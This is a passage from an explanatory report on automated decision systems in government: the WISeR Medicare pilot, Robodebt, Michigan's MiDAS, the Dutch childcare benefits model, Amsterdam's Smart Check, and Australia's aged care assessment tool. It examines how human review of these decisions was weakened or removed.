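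Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre that runs the trial, said it aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care. CMS launched the trial about six months after announcing it, and this rushed start explains some of the failures. Better software could shorten the waits, but the way CMS pays the companies would still give them an incentive to refuse care.

### Attempts to end the trial

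CMS started WISeR by publishing a notice, without sending it to Congress as a new rule. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes CMS, argued that the notice was only guidance. The GAO disagreed on 12 May 2026, finding that the notice substantially affected the rights of doctors and patients, partly because changing who reviews claims, and how, could change the results even though the coverage criteria stayed the same.

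The decision gave opponents a way to force a vote, though it did not stop the trial. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can use a special procedure to cancel a recent rule. Democrats introduced resolutions in both chambers, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Democrats ramp up efforts to repeal Medicare prior authorization pilot*. To succeed, a resolution would have needed to pass the House and the Senate and get the president's signature.

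The Senate voted along party lines on 16 July to reject the bid to end the trial (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). The vote was 50–46 (Common Dreams, *'Their Goal Is to Destroy Medicare'*). Democrats had earlier tried to block the trial through amendments to spending bills and separate legislation, but failed. Efforts to cut off its funding continue.

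EFF's March 2026 lawsuit seeks to make CMS release records, as Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* explains. The suit does not ask a court to halt the trial either. CMS has so far released about 1,800 pages, including its contracts with the six companies.

CMS still plans to expand the trial. It is also introducing an exemption for doctors who have submitted at least 10 requests and had at least 90% of them approved. The exemption would spare them the paperwork and limit the companies' incentive to refuse requests, because the companies earn nothing from exempt doctors.

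A CMS planning document from June 2025 lists services the agency could add in later years, including cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances. According to EFF, the document acknowledges that some of these would need decisions on a "more urgent or emergent basis". The companies have had trouble meeting a 72-hour limit for decisions even for the current treatments, which CMS chose partly because patients could wait for them.

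## Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS, where automation removed human checks

In the 2010s, two welfare agencies often made decisions without even the human check required in Medicare's WISeR trial, where a clinician must agree to every refusal. Australia's Robodebt scheme (2015 to 2019) demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of people who had claimed benefits. MiDAS, the computer system of Michigan's unemployment agency, accused tens of thousands of people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. Both systems assumed that earnings arrived evenly over time, which was false for many claimants.

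### How averaging creates a debt

Australian income support depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had records of the fortnightly income people had declared. The tax office had records of what each employer had paid them, often only as a total for the year.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. According to its overview chapter, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the software compared the two sets of records and prompted the recipient to explain any difference online. If she didn't reply, couldn't explain it, or only confirmed the employer's total, the software divided that total equally among the fortnights. If the average was more than she could earn without losing benefit, it recorded an overpayment.

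For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, or A$26,000 in all. She then loses her job, claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights and correctly declares no income. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 evenly over all 26 fortnights, which assigns her an income of A$1,000 in each, including those in which she earned nothing.

Suppose the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified rule invented for this example). On an income of A$1,000 a fortnight, the reduction is (1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = A$450. The software therefore calculates that the department overpaid her by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, a total of A$5,850. With the 10% penalty that Robodebt could add, the department demands A$6,435 from her, although she owes nothing.

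If her employer had told the tax office exactly when she worked, the same software would have found no debt, because it would have assigned A$2,000 to each of the fortnights in which she claimed no benefit. But employers only had to report the financial year, so whether the software found a debt could depend on how precisely an employer had filled in the dates.

Averaging is reliable only when income is steady. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, notes in Austaxpolicy that this is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, especially students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year. The department had evidence of the problem before the government approved the scheme. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with ones staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt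 Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure doesn't measure the size of the differences.

### What compliance officers had done

The department had matched its records against tax data for years, but it had used the result only to decide which files to open.

| Step | Before Robodebt | Under Robodebt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing cases | About 20,000 files a year, with the largest discrepancies and strongest signs of overpayment | 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years, with later years added |
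| Checking the file | A compliance officer read it and contacted the recipient | In most cases, the plan was for nobody to |
| Finding detailed pay records | The officer could require them from the employer | The recipient had to find them |
| If the discrepancy remained unexplained | The officer sought the employer's records | The software averaged the employer's total |

Officers had sometimes averaged income too, usually when the recipient agreed that her income had been regular. The law allowed this because the officer had other evidence that the average was right.

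Robodebt kept the calculation but stopped gathering the evidence to support it, and moved the burden of proof to recipients, who were least able to meet it. Unlike the department, they had no legal power to demand records from employers. They had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and some recipients did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits.

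The department deliberately made it hard to reach staff who might have helped. It left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters, and managers told officers to send callers back to the website, because the savings depended on minimising staff time.

Officials later defended averaging as a "last resort" for people who had failed to supply better information. But about 60% of people in the 2015 pilot never responded. Some had moved house, and others no longer checked an online account they had used for a benefit that ended years before. From September 2016, the department sent out 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files officers had previously reviewed in a year. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

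### Savings first, legal advice later

Robodebt began with a demand for savings. The government had promised to control the budget, and compliance staff at Human Services were under pressure to do more reviews. In late 2014, they took a proposal to calculate debts by averaging income to the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law. Its lawyers advised that such debts might not be consistent with the legislation.

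A memo in February 2015 told ministers that the scheme would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, approved further work on 20 February. By 3 March, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging and said no legislation was necessary. The proposal still covered 866,857 cases, and the expected savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved thought averaging had been abandoned, since the savings could not have been achieved without it.

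In May 2015, the government put the scheme in its budget as the largest part of a package that was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The law had not changed, but advice that averaging was unlawful would now have left a gap of about A$1.1 billion for someone to fill or explain, whereas before the budget the department would only have lost a proposal. Ministers then made the gap larger by adding more tax years in later budget updates.

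Officials already knew what ministers wanted when they removed averaging from the Cabinet proposal. They did this before the budget was settled, so booking the savings early can't be the whole explanation. Not everyone acted dishonestly. The Royal Commission found no evidence that the two compliance managers who developed the idea knew averaging was unlawful, and neither was a lawyer.

### Advice, rulings and warnings that changed nothing

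In January 2017, as newspapers reported many cases of false debts, the acting head of the Department of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging. The Royal Commission found that Kathryn Campbell, the department's permanent head, told staff to stop working on the request because the answer might expose the scheme to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating it. In *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Campbell had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

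Social Services got new advice from one of the lawyers behind the 2014 opinion. She wrote that the department could act on averaged income "as a last resort", but cited no statute or case. The Royal Commission found that pressure from a colleague had influenced her. Social Services sent the new advice to the Ombudsman and withheld the 2014 opinion. When his office asked again, officials supplied both and falsely said that the scheme had changed in between. In April 2017, the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited his report against critics from then on.

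In August 2018, the outside law firm Clayton Utz advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible. Nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it.

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside a number of debts when recipients challenged them, because average income alone could not prove what someone had earned. Human Services did not appeal against these rulings or change its method. It found other evidence of each successful recipient's earnings and went on averaging everyone else's income. Losing a case affected only one debt, whereas an appeal might have led to a ruling that threatened every debt based on averaging. The tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions, so other recipients could not easily learn of them.

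The department tried something similar in 2019, when a recipient named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. It recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without defending averaging. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who concluded in September that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government settled a second case, *Amato*, with a court declaration to that effect, and in November announced that it would stop raising debts by averaging alone.

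Warnings from staff had even less effect. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) recounts that in 2014 Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, was uneasy that nobody had tested the proposal with policy staff, lawyers or outside groups. In early 2016, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her superiors that the process could not gather the information needed to investigate a discrepancy. She wrote to Campbell in January 2017, and the Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with her concerns. Staff had also drafted a brief on the pilot for the secretary, but a manager stopped it.

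SBS reported that a later inquiry into officials' conduct found that senior leaders at Human Services were intimidating and that colleagues often treated criticism as delaying government policy. Taylor knew how to check a debt and could see that the new process skipped those checks, but she had no power to restore the old process.

### Repayments and accountability

In 2020, the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people. It wrote off a total of A$1.751 billion in debts. It also settled a class action, which The New Daily (2024) valued at A$1.8 billion in repayments and compensation. Most of that was money the government had no right to. Compensation was A$112 million, and 54% of recipients got less than A$300, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. The law firm behind the class action then looked at new claims, and a further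 settlement followed in 2025.

Robodebt was meant to save money but lost it. Bill Shorten, the minister responsible when the inquiry reported, quoted its estimates that the scheme had cost about A$971 million to run, suspend and wind back, and had a net cost of about A$565 million. These figures exclude the harm to recipients. Several people with Robodebt debts died by suicide, and at least two families told the government that the scheme had contributed.

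Inquiries under the public service code of conduct later found that Campbell had breached it 12 times and her successor, Renée Leon, 13 times, SBS reported. The Royal Commission, however, credited Leon with taking the first steps to end the scheme. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two other officials, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services staff while they prepared the Cabinet proposal, and Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four people referred to it, including Campbell and Morrison. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because key admissions they had made were not admissible in a criminal trial.

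The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also tried to make governments check the law before they count savings. It recommended that each budget proposal state whether it needs new legislation, with any legal advice attached, and that departments document the assumptions behind savings from compliance schemes. According to Services Australia, the agency that replaced Human Services, the government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle. Critics still compare newer systems, including the tool that assesses older Australians for care, with Robodebt.

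### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's automation went further than Australia's because the state used it to accuse people of dishonesty. Between October 2013 and August 2015, MiDAS checked unemployment claims for fraud and assessed the penalties. Of the cases the state later reviewed, MiDAS had resolved about two thirds by itself and referred the rest to an investigator.

Averaging caused many of the false findings. Employers reported wages by the quarter, while claimants reported them by the week. Suppose a man earns $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses his job and claims unemployment benefits for the remaining seven. Spread over 13 weeks, his wages come to $600 a week, so he appears to have worked throughout his claim and hidden the wages.

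Michigan charged a penalty of four times the disputed amount, the highest rate in the country, and collected it from wages and tax refunds, Government Technology reported. The penalty on a disputed $2,100 would be $8,400. The state later refunded $20.8 million to people it had wrongly penalised and dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to WKAR (2017).

### What the state's reviews can show

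The state reviewed its fraud findings in stages:

| Findings reviewed | Cases | Share reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully automated, first review (2016) | 22,427 | 93% |
| Fully automated, final review (August 2017) | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some staff involvement, interim review (May 2017) | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Referred to an investigator, final review (August 2017) | 22,589 | 44% |

The best-known figure, 93%, covers only the first batch. *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (Michigan Building Trades, 2017) gives the counts behind it. The fair comparison is between 85% and 44%, both from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

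The error rate was about half as high in the cases that went to investigators. Investigators may have helped lower it, but those cases were probably stronger to begin with. Suppose instead that only 15% of the software's accusations were sound in both groups. Out of 1,000 accusations, 150 would be sound and 850 wrong. For the wrong ones to make up 44% of the findings that remained, investigators would have had to clear about 732 of the 850, even if they never cleared anyone guilty. To end up with 22,589 findings, they would have had to start with about 84,000 accusations, more than all the findings in both groups together.

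The investigators also worked under the agency's rules. In the interim review, 72% of the reversals involved wages that the agency had averaged over a quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor later disallowed, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). If the findings based on averaged wages had stood, the reversal rate would have been about 13% instead of 47.5%. Investigators who accept averaged wages as proof will repeat the software's mistake, even if they read the file carefully.

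A careful investigator could have caught some of the other errors. In 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and obtained information it had lacked.

The reviews showed that the state had accused people of fraud without adequate evidence. A reversal doesn't prove that the claimant was entitled to the money, because the agency reversed findings based on averaged earnings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and many employers didn't. The reviews also covered the 62,784 cases from the period that had not gone through appeals, compared with only 4,955 that had. The state reversed about 70% of the cases without appeals, so the lack of an appeal was not evidence that an accusation was right.

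### Whether manual checking could have kept up

Both governments argued that they were recovering real overpayments and that automation let them do it with limited staff. Lynda Robinson, a spokeswoman for Michigan's agency, told Northern Express that the system was meant to free staff to help people who qualified for benefits.

The argument for automation has some force. Australian compliance officers reviewing 20,000 files a year would have needed 43 years to get through 866,857 discrepancies. Some recipients had been overpaid, and irregular earnings made honest mistakes easy. Michigan said that most people whose fraud findings it reversed had received money they weren't entitled to, but had not meant to cheat. That would justify recovering the money, but not charging a penalty of four times the amount.

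The Australian department also pointed out that about 80% of its letters from the second half of 2016 had ended in a debt. This was poor evidence that the debts were real, because averaging income could produce a debt for someone who owed nothing, and the 80% included those false debts.

The backlog also contained less money than its size suggested. Officers had already reviewed the files with the largest discrepancies, which had probably yielded most of what people owed. If checking one of the remaining files cost A$400 and uncovered an average of A$300 in genuine debt, the department would lose A$100 per file. If it instead sent a letter for A$5 and left the checking to the recipient, the same file would appear to yield A$295, but only because the department would not be counting the hours the recipient spent looking for payslips.

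The department could have used the software to pick files and kept the old checks, but it would have pursued fewer cases and saved less money. The website worked so badly that the department still had to hire many temporary staff to answer enquiries. In 2017, it also restored a manual step before the system applied an average. This gave staff a part in the process, but it did not require the employer's records that had made the old reviews reliable, and the averaging continued for more than two years.

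Michigan stopped automated fraud findings in August 2015 and now requires staff to review every accusation. In 2021, a lawyer for claimants told Bridge Michigan that he still received calls every day about similar problems.

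## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and reviewers who were not told why

Unlike Robodebt, the Dutch system for checking childcare benefit kept its human reviewers. From 2013 to 2019, a statistical model picked the applications most likely to contain errors, and an official at the tax authority checked each one by hand. The official could approve the application but had no way of knowing why the model had picked it. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as one part of a larger scandal in which the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

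### How the model chose applications

Dutch parents who work or study can claim back part of what they pay for registered childcare, from a third for those on high incomes to 96% for those on low incomes. The tax authority's benefits division pays in advance and works out the exact amount later, so parents who received too much must repay the difference. Paying in advance gets money to families quickly, but it also lets mistakes build up and makes the scheme easier to abuse.

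The model was meant to find mistakes before they grew. The Dutch finance ministry explained to parliament how it worked (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). Staff trained it on thousands of past applications that officials had checked and found correct or incorrect. The software weighted several dozen indicators by how strongly each was associated with incorrect applications. The indicators included family income, number of children, benefit debts and the distance from home to the nursery. Every month, the model gave each new or changed application a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2.

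One indicator raised the score of applicants who did not have Dutch nationality. People with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. The ministry gives two reasons for including the indicator. Staff had found more mistakes in applications from people without Dutch nationality, who sometimes had trouble applying. A criminal gang had also brought people over from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. The indicator grouped all nationalities other than Dutch together, although that fraud had little bearing on, for example, a Swedish parent. As the training data came to include more correct applications from foreign parents, the indicator carried less weight. The division removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors.

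Officials received the 100 applications with the highest scores for checking, according to *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The benefits division also described a slightly different rule, in which officials in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8 and then the next highest. The ministry says the number checked depended on how many staff were available, so the same score could lead to a check in one month and not in another.

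The model was trained to predict whether an official would find an application incorrect, but officials' findings could be wrong. The ministry admits that officials wrongly cut benefits when parents did not send in documents or when the division failed to record them properly. It also says that the division retrained the model on applications that officials had checked. A lost document could therefore have made the model more likely to rate similar parents' applications as incorrect. Officials also checked some randomly chosen applications, which would have reduced this problem but not removed it.

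### Checking a file without a reason

Amnesty reports that officials received no information about why an application had a high score. The ministry confirms this and adds that the officials did not see the score either. They compared the application with the legal requirements and asked the parent for documents if something looked wrong.

Suppose the model flags an application mainly because the nursery is 60 kilometres from the parent's home. An official who knew this could ask about the distance, learn that the nursery is next to the parent's workplace, and approve the application that day. If she isn't told the reason, she can check the distance, the hours, the contract and the income, but even if they all look fine, she can't tell whether she has resolved the problem or missed it. She may well ask for more documents to be safe.

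A search of the whole file is also likely to find a mistake. If a file has to meet 20 requirements and an honest parent has a 3% chance of making a mistake on each, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. An official who checked everything would therefore find a mistake in nearly half the files, even if the model chose them at random, compared with 3% for an official who checked only the distance. The flags would then look accurate, although many of the mistakes had nothing to do with the scores.

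Hiding the score also hides useful differences between files. Suppose an official receives equal numbers of applications with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and the scores are fair estimates of the chance of an error. If she knows only that the model selected them, she should estimate a 65% chance of error in each. That is too high for the families with scores of 0.4, and it gives her a reason to keep looking in files she might otherwise have approved.

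Hiding a score from reviewers at first can guard against automation bias, but they eventually see the output and can question it. The Dutch officials never saw why the system had selected a file. If they had seen "not Dutch" among the reasons in file after file, some might have objected to the indicator.

Officials who did not know the reason for a flag could not give it to parents. Parents who asked which information was wrong or missing often got no answer, and Amnesty says the tax authority consistently refused to explain its decisions. Data protection law did little to help parents, because its duties to explain were limited and poorly enforced. In July 2017, the tax authority also wrongly told the data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. The director of the benefits division corrected this in April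 2019.

The division later designed a replacement that gives officials the reason for each selection, which they pass on to the applicant. It might select a rent benefit application because the stated rent has changed three times in quick succession, and the official can then ask whether the applicant knows which figure to enter. In September 2021, the division decided to try the replacement on 500 rent benefit applications.

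### How a small error could cost the whole benefit

Even if officials had known why a case was flagged, they could not have decided what the consequences of an error should be. According to Amnesty, a missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parent's own share, was enough for the authority to reclaim the entire benefit and stop future payments.

Suppose two families each have childcare costs of €8,000 a year. One has a low income and receives 96% of the cost, or €7,680. The other has a high income and receives a third, or about €2,670. Each pays the nursery €100 less than its own share. If the authority reclaimed only the shortfall, each family would owe €100. Under the all-or-nothing approach, the poorer family owes €7,680 and the richer one about €2,670. The poorer family loses nearly three times as much for the same mistake because it received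 more help.

The official could also label a parent a fraudster, even for a minor error. If a parent with this label had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, the authority automatically assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence and refused to let the parent repay in instalments. In the example, the poorer family would have to repay €7,680 all at once, while the richer one could still ask to spread its debt. The authority used the €3,000 threshold to process thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly. This fixed rule replaced a judgement about what each parent had intended, and it required no statistical model.

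The ministry defended early checks on the grounds that they spared families large repayments later. If a parent receives €100 a month too much, an official who notices after two months reclaims €200, rather than €1,200 at the end of the year. This is a good reason to check early, but it assumes that parents repay only the excess. The ministry concedes that the checks often led to large repayments because the authority applied the law so strictly.

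Appeals did not solve the problem. The lower house's inquiry report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (Tweede Kamer, 2024), found that the administrative courts knew about distressing cases and ignored them, and that parliament passed bad laws and then failed to repair them. The officials who checked applications therefore had less authority than their right to approve or correct a claim suggests. They could decide whether a parent had made a mistake, but had little room to be lenient when the mistake was minor.

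### Fraud teams that had to cover their costs

Benefit fraud had been a prominent political issue in the Netherlands since the 1980s, and enforcement became harsher from 2011. The Bulgarian case added to the pressure. In 2013, the tax authority formed a team (CAF, by its Dutch initials) to find people who organised fraud, such as the owners of childminding agencies. The 2024 inquiry found that members of parliament and journalists had helped drive the tougher approach.

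Drawing on the 2020 parliamentary inquiry, Amnesty reports that the authority was also expected to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the costs of its new methods, including the model. The 2024 inquiry connects this with budget cuts. Agencies that had lost funding made "business cases" that justified spending on enforcement by the money they expected to recover. According to the inquiry, this gave them a reason to look for more fraud even where there was none.

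The all-or-nothing approach made such a target much easier to meet. Suppose a team costs €800,000 a year, and the typical family it investigates has received €12,000 in benefit, of which €500 was too much. The team needs 1,600 families to cover its costs if it reclaims only the €500, but only 67 if it reclaims everything. A manager who had to break even would have had good reason to defend the strict reading of the law, whether or not the families had meant to cheat.

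This incentive was weaker than the one in WISeR, where review companies receive a share of the savings. But under this kind of target, a euro reclaimed over a missing signature counts the same as a euro reclaimed from a criminal gang. A target based on confirmed fraud, or one that subtracted money the authority later had to return, would have given the teams more reason to check whether a parent was guilty.

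### Harm from the model, the law and the fraud teams

Amnesty calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal and states that it doesn't attribute all the harm to discrimination. This is more careful than the common account, which presents the scandal as the work of a discriminatory algorithm. The table separates the three main causes.

| Cause | Effect on families | Would it have happened without the model? |
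| --- | --- | --- |
| The model | More checks on foreign and low-income parents, and delayed payments | No, unless officials had selected the same families by other means |
| The law and its strict application | Loss of the whole benefit over a small error | Yes, whenever an official found such an error |
| Fraud teams' own searches | Investigation of whole groups, sometimes by nationality | Yes |

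The model could harm a family even if the official made no mistake. New applicants sometimes waited several months for their first payment. Amnesty says selection led to the immediate suspension of benefits, but the ministry says families already receiving benefit kept their existing payments and waited only for the increase they had requested. An official who approved an application could not undo the delay. She also could not correct the imbalance in who faced checks, because she saw only the applications the model had selected.

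The ministry found that parents who lived in cities, had no Dutch nationality, had no partner or had a household income below €20,000 were considerably overrepresented among the 1,000 highest scores. It attributes this partly to poorer families receiving larger benefits, but says it can't rule out bias.

Fraud teams could single people out without a model. Amnesty describes how, after a warning about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials chose to investigate all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. At least 97% of them had not been part of the warning. Fraud teams did sometimes look up the model's scores for people they were already investigating.

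A rough calculation suggests that the model did not select most of the victims. If officials received 100 childcare applications a month from April 2013 to November 2019, they checked about 8,000. By June 2021, the government had already compensated 19,000 parents. The number of checks may have been higher, since the division also described the rule based on a score of 0.8. But unless it was much higher, most of these parents must have come to the authority's attention in some other way.

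The Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, assessed the two uses of nationality separately and found both unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that the tax authority had unlawfully kept records of Dutch applicants' second nationalities. The regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million, Nextens reported. In its reply to Amnesty, the government pointed out that the regulator had not found that officials stopped anyone's benefit because of nationality. Amnesty answered that the discrimination had happened earlier, when the model selected people for checks. Both statements can be true, because fair treatment by the reviewer could not make the selection fair.

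The 2020 inquiry also looked beyond the model. According to the Dutch cabinet's later summary, it concluded that the state had violated the basic principles of the rule of law in how it ran childcare benefits. A fairer model would have spread the checks more evenly, but parents who had made small mistakes would still have lost their entire benefit.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model, Smart Check, for a similar job. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry describes it as a tool to help city staff decide which welfare applications to investigate. Human investigators would still examine the cases. The city assessed the tool's likely effects on privacy and human rights, and tested it for bias before using it on live applications.

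In 2025, MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published findings based on several versions of the model and data on how it had evaluated real applicants. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a commentary on the case, says that the model used 15 criteria, none of them a sensitive characteristic such as nationality. The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each criterion, so staff can see how much each one raised a score. The childcare officials had lacked this information.

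Early tests showed bias against migrants and men, according to the same commentary. In response, the developers reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more than others. The live pilot then showed bias against Dutch nationals and women instead.

Reweighting can produce this result because it changes whom a model flags without giving it any new information about who is entitled to welfare. Suppose a model wrongly flags 30 migrants and 10 Dutch nationals a month. Developers reweight the data until the model wrongly flags only 10 migrants, but the city still wants to investigate the same number of people. The model must now flag 20 other people, some of whom may be Dutch nationals who have done nothing wrong. A test on past cases may not reveal this if the people who apply during the pilot differ from those in the old data.

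The city concluded that Smart Check was neither fair nor effective enough, according to an account of the investigation published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Because the model failed on both counts, the city had little reason to continue. If the model had been biased but had found far more unlawful claims, the city would have faced a difficult choice between fairness and accuracy. The register lists September 2023 as the end date.

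Amsterdam's human investigators did not prevent the bias, but the city measured it during a pilot and stopped. The tax authority used its model for more than six years and, in that time, evaluated how the software worked, how staff handled the cases and how much money the checks brought in. The ministry admits that it did not look closely enough at the results as a whole until late 2019, when an outside committee asked about them.

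## Australia's aged care assessment tool, which assessors may not overrule

The Dutch officials could approve a family's application, but they didn't know why the model had selected it. Aged care assessors in Australia, by contrast, may spend up to three hours with an older person and learn a great deal about her, but since 1 November 2025 the law has barred them from changing the level of home care funding that an algorithm calculates from the assessors' answers.

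The algorithm is part of the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire run by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing. It controls entry to Support at Home, a government programme that subsidises services such as cleaning, food preparation and gardening for older people who want to stay out of a nursing home. More than 390,000 people had ongoing packages at the end of June 2026, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

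### From an interview to a funding level

An assessor interviews the older person, by telephone in about 24% of cases, and records her physical, cognitive and social needs. Where they are relevant, the assessor also uses some of 11 clinically validated instruments, such as a depression scale or a mobility test. The assessor then runs the algorithm. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), a set of internal emails and briefing papers that officials released under freedom of information law, describes the calculation in three layers:

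- what the person can and can't do for herself
- how well her needs are already being met
- "compounding factors", which make her case more complex than others with similar abilities and support.

The tool assigns each applicant one of eight funding levels or a place in a separate home support programme, or classifies them as ineligible for ongoing help. A second algorithm sets their priority in the queue.

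Level 1 is worth A$10,731 a year and level 8 A$78,106, according to the Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. A mistake of one level can give a person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year too much or too little.

In New South Wales, 514 people received level 6 in the March 2026 quarter, compared with 2,774 who received level 5 and 2,519 who received level 7, according to GEN Aged Care Data's *Support at Home Program* (2026). Perhaps few people have needs that fit level 6, or perhaps its criteria are too narrow, but the totals are consistent with both explanations.

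Assessors can also type notes, but the algorithm doesn't use them. Suppose an 83-year-old woman can physically shower alone but has been too frightened to do so since a fall. If the fixed questions record only that she can, her fear will appear in the notes but won't affect her funding.

The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials told a Senate inquiry it was "not practical" to include assessors' notes in the funding calculation. A fixed rule needs answers in a standard form. Someone would have to decide how much weight to give a sentence about fear, and two people might decide differently, which is the kind of variation the government wanted to remove. Officials said the notes still help the assessor write a support plan. But the plan only determines how to use the funding, so people with the same coded answers receive the same amount even if their notes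 are very different.

### How assessors lost the override

Assessors could override the tool throughout the department's first trial of it, a small one in 2022. Flinders University oversaw the trial, in which assessors interviewed actors playing older people.

A live trial followed in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. The department hired Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, to review the data. The department had not yet decided how far a person would keep the final say over funding. Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data could support a system that ran alongside human funding decisions. It said its review did not cover whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker, and that it would be prudent to run such a system for a period before it affected anyone's funding.

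The review also found that assessors made very little use of the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them how important the tests were. Fewer than 3% of participants completed the depression or incontinence questionnaires, probably because most didn't meet the criteria for them.

According to evidence at the Senate hearing, the decision to remove the override came in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. When senators asked who had made it, Greg Pugh, a senior official in the department, answered that it was "made by government".

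The department's guidance took much longer to change. In May 2025, its guide still allowed assessors to override the tool, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks 'AI' v 'algorithm' rather than answer the question*. Officials were still finalising their explanation of the new policy in mid-October, about two weeks before it took effect. Care providers and assessors said they heard about the policy only a few days before it started.

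The new manual limited overrides to short-term care, such as end-of-life support, and to residential care. Assessors were not allowed to use an override to move somebody from level 3 to level 4, for example. In talking points for calls to the organisations that employ assessors, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing based this limit on section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025. The section sets out the criteria for each level, and officials read it as leaving no room to approve any other level. The same papers contain a draft answer to a question about how the department could trust the algorithm after "removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The answer relies on the 22,000 trial assessments, although Taylor Fry had not examined whether they justified removing the human decision-maker.

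The override button stayed in the software because assessors still needed it for short-term and residential care, but they had to give a reason whenever they used it. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts, though it promised to be "supportive and educational" at first. Those contracts were worth A$1.5 billion over five years, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*, so the organisations had a strong commercial reason to make sure their assessors followed the manual.

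Most reviewers in the earlier cases had formal authority that they could not use in practice. Australia removed even aged care assessors' formal authority over funding levels.

### What the human decision-maker decides

Formally, a person still makes each decision. After the assessor's interview, an official called an assessment delegate approves the services and the funding level. David Pocock, an independent senator, asked what the delegate was for if they could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary in the department, replied that the delegate was "a point of check and balance" who made sure that assessors had filled in the tool as their training required. She said the assessor's own decision was to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers described the person accurately.

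If an assessor records that a man can walk unaided when he can't, the man may be placed a level too low, and a careful delegate might notice the mistake. But checking the answers can't reveal a fault in the rules, so if every answer is right and the funding is still too low, the delegate has nothing to correct. Officials could not tell the Senate how many times delegates had challenged a result.

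An assessor who thinks a result is wrong also has a reason to change an answer, as some claims adjusters did with Colossus. If many assessors did this, their assessments would be less reliable data for improving the algorithm.

### The argument for fixed rules

The government mainly argues that the old system was unfair. Pugh told the Senate that people with similar clinical needs had received "vastly different outcomes" depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20–25% of approvals under the old programme were for level four, its highest level, but in some jurisdictions up to 60% were.

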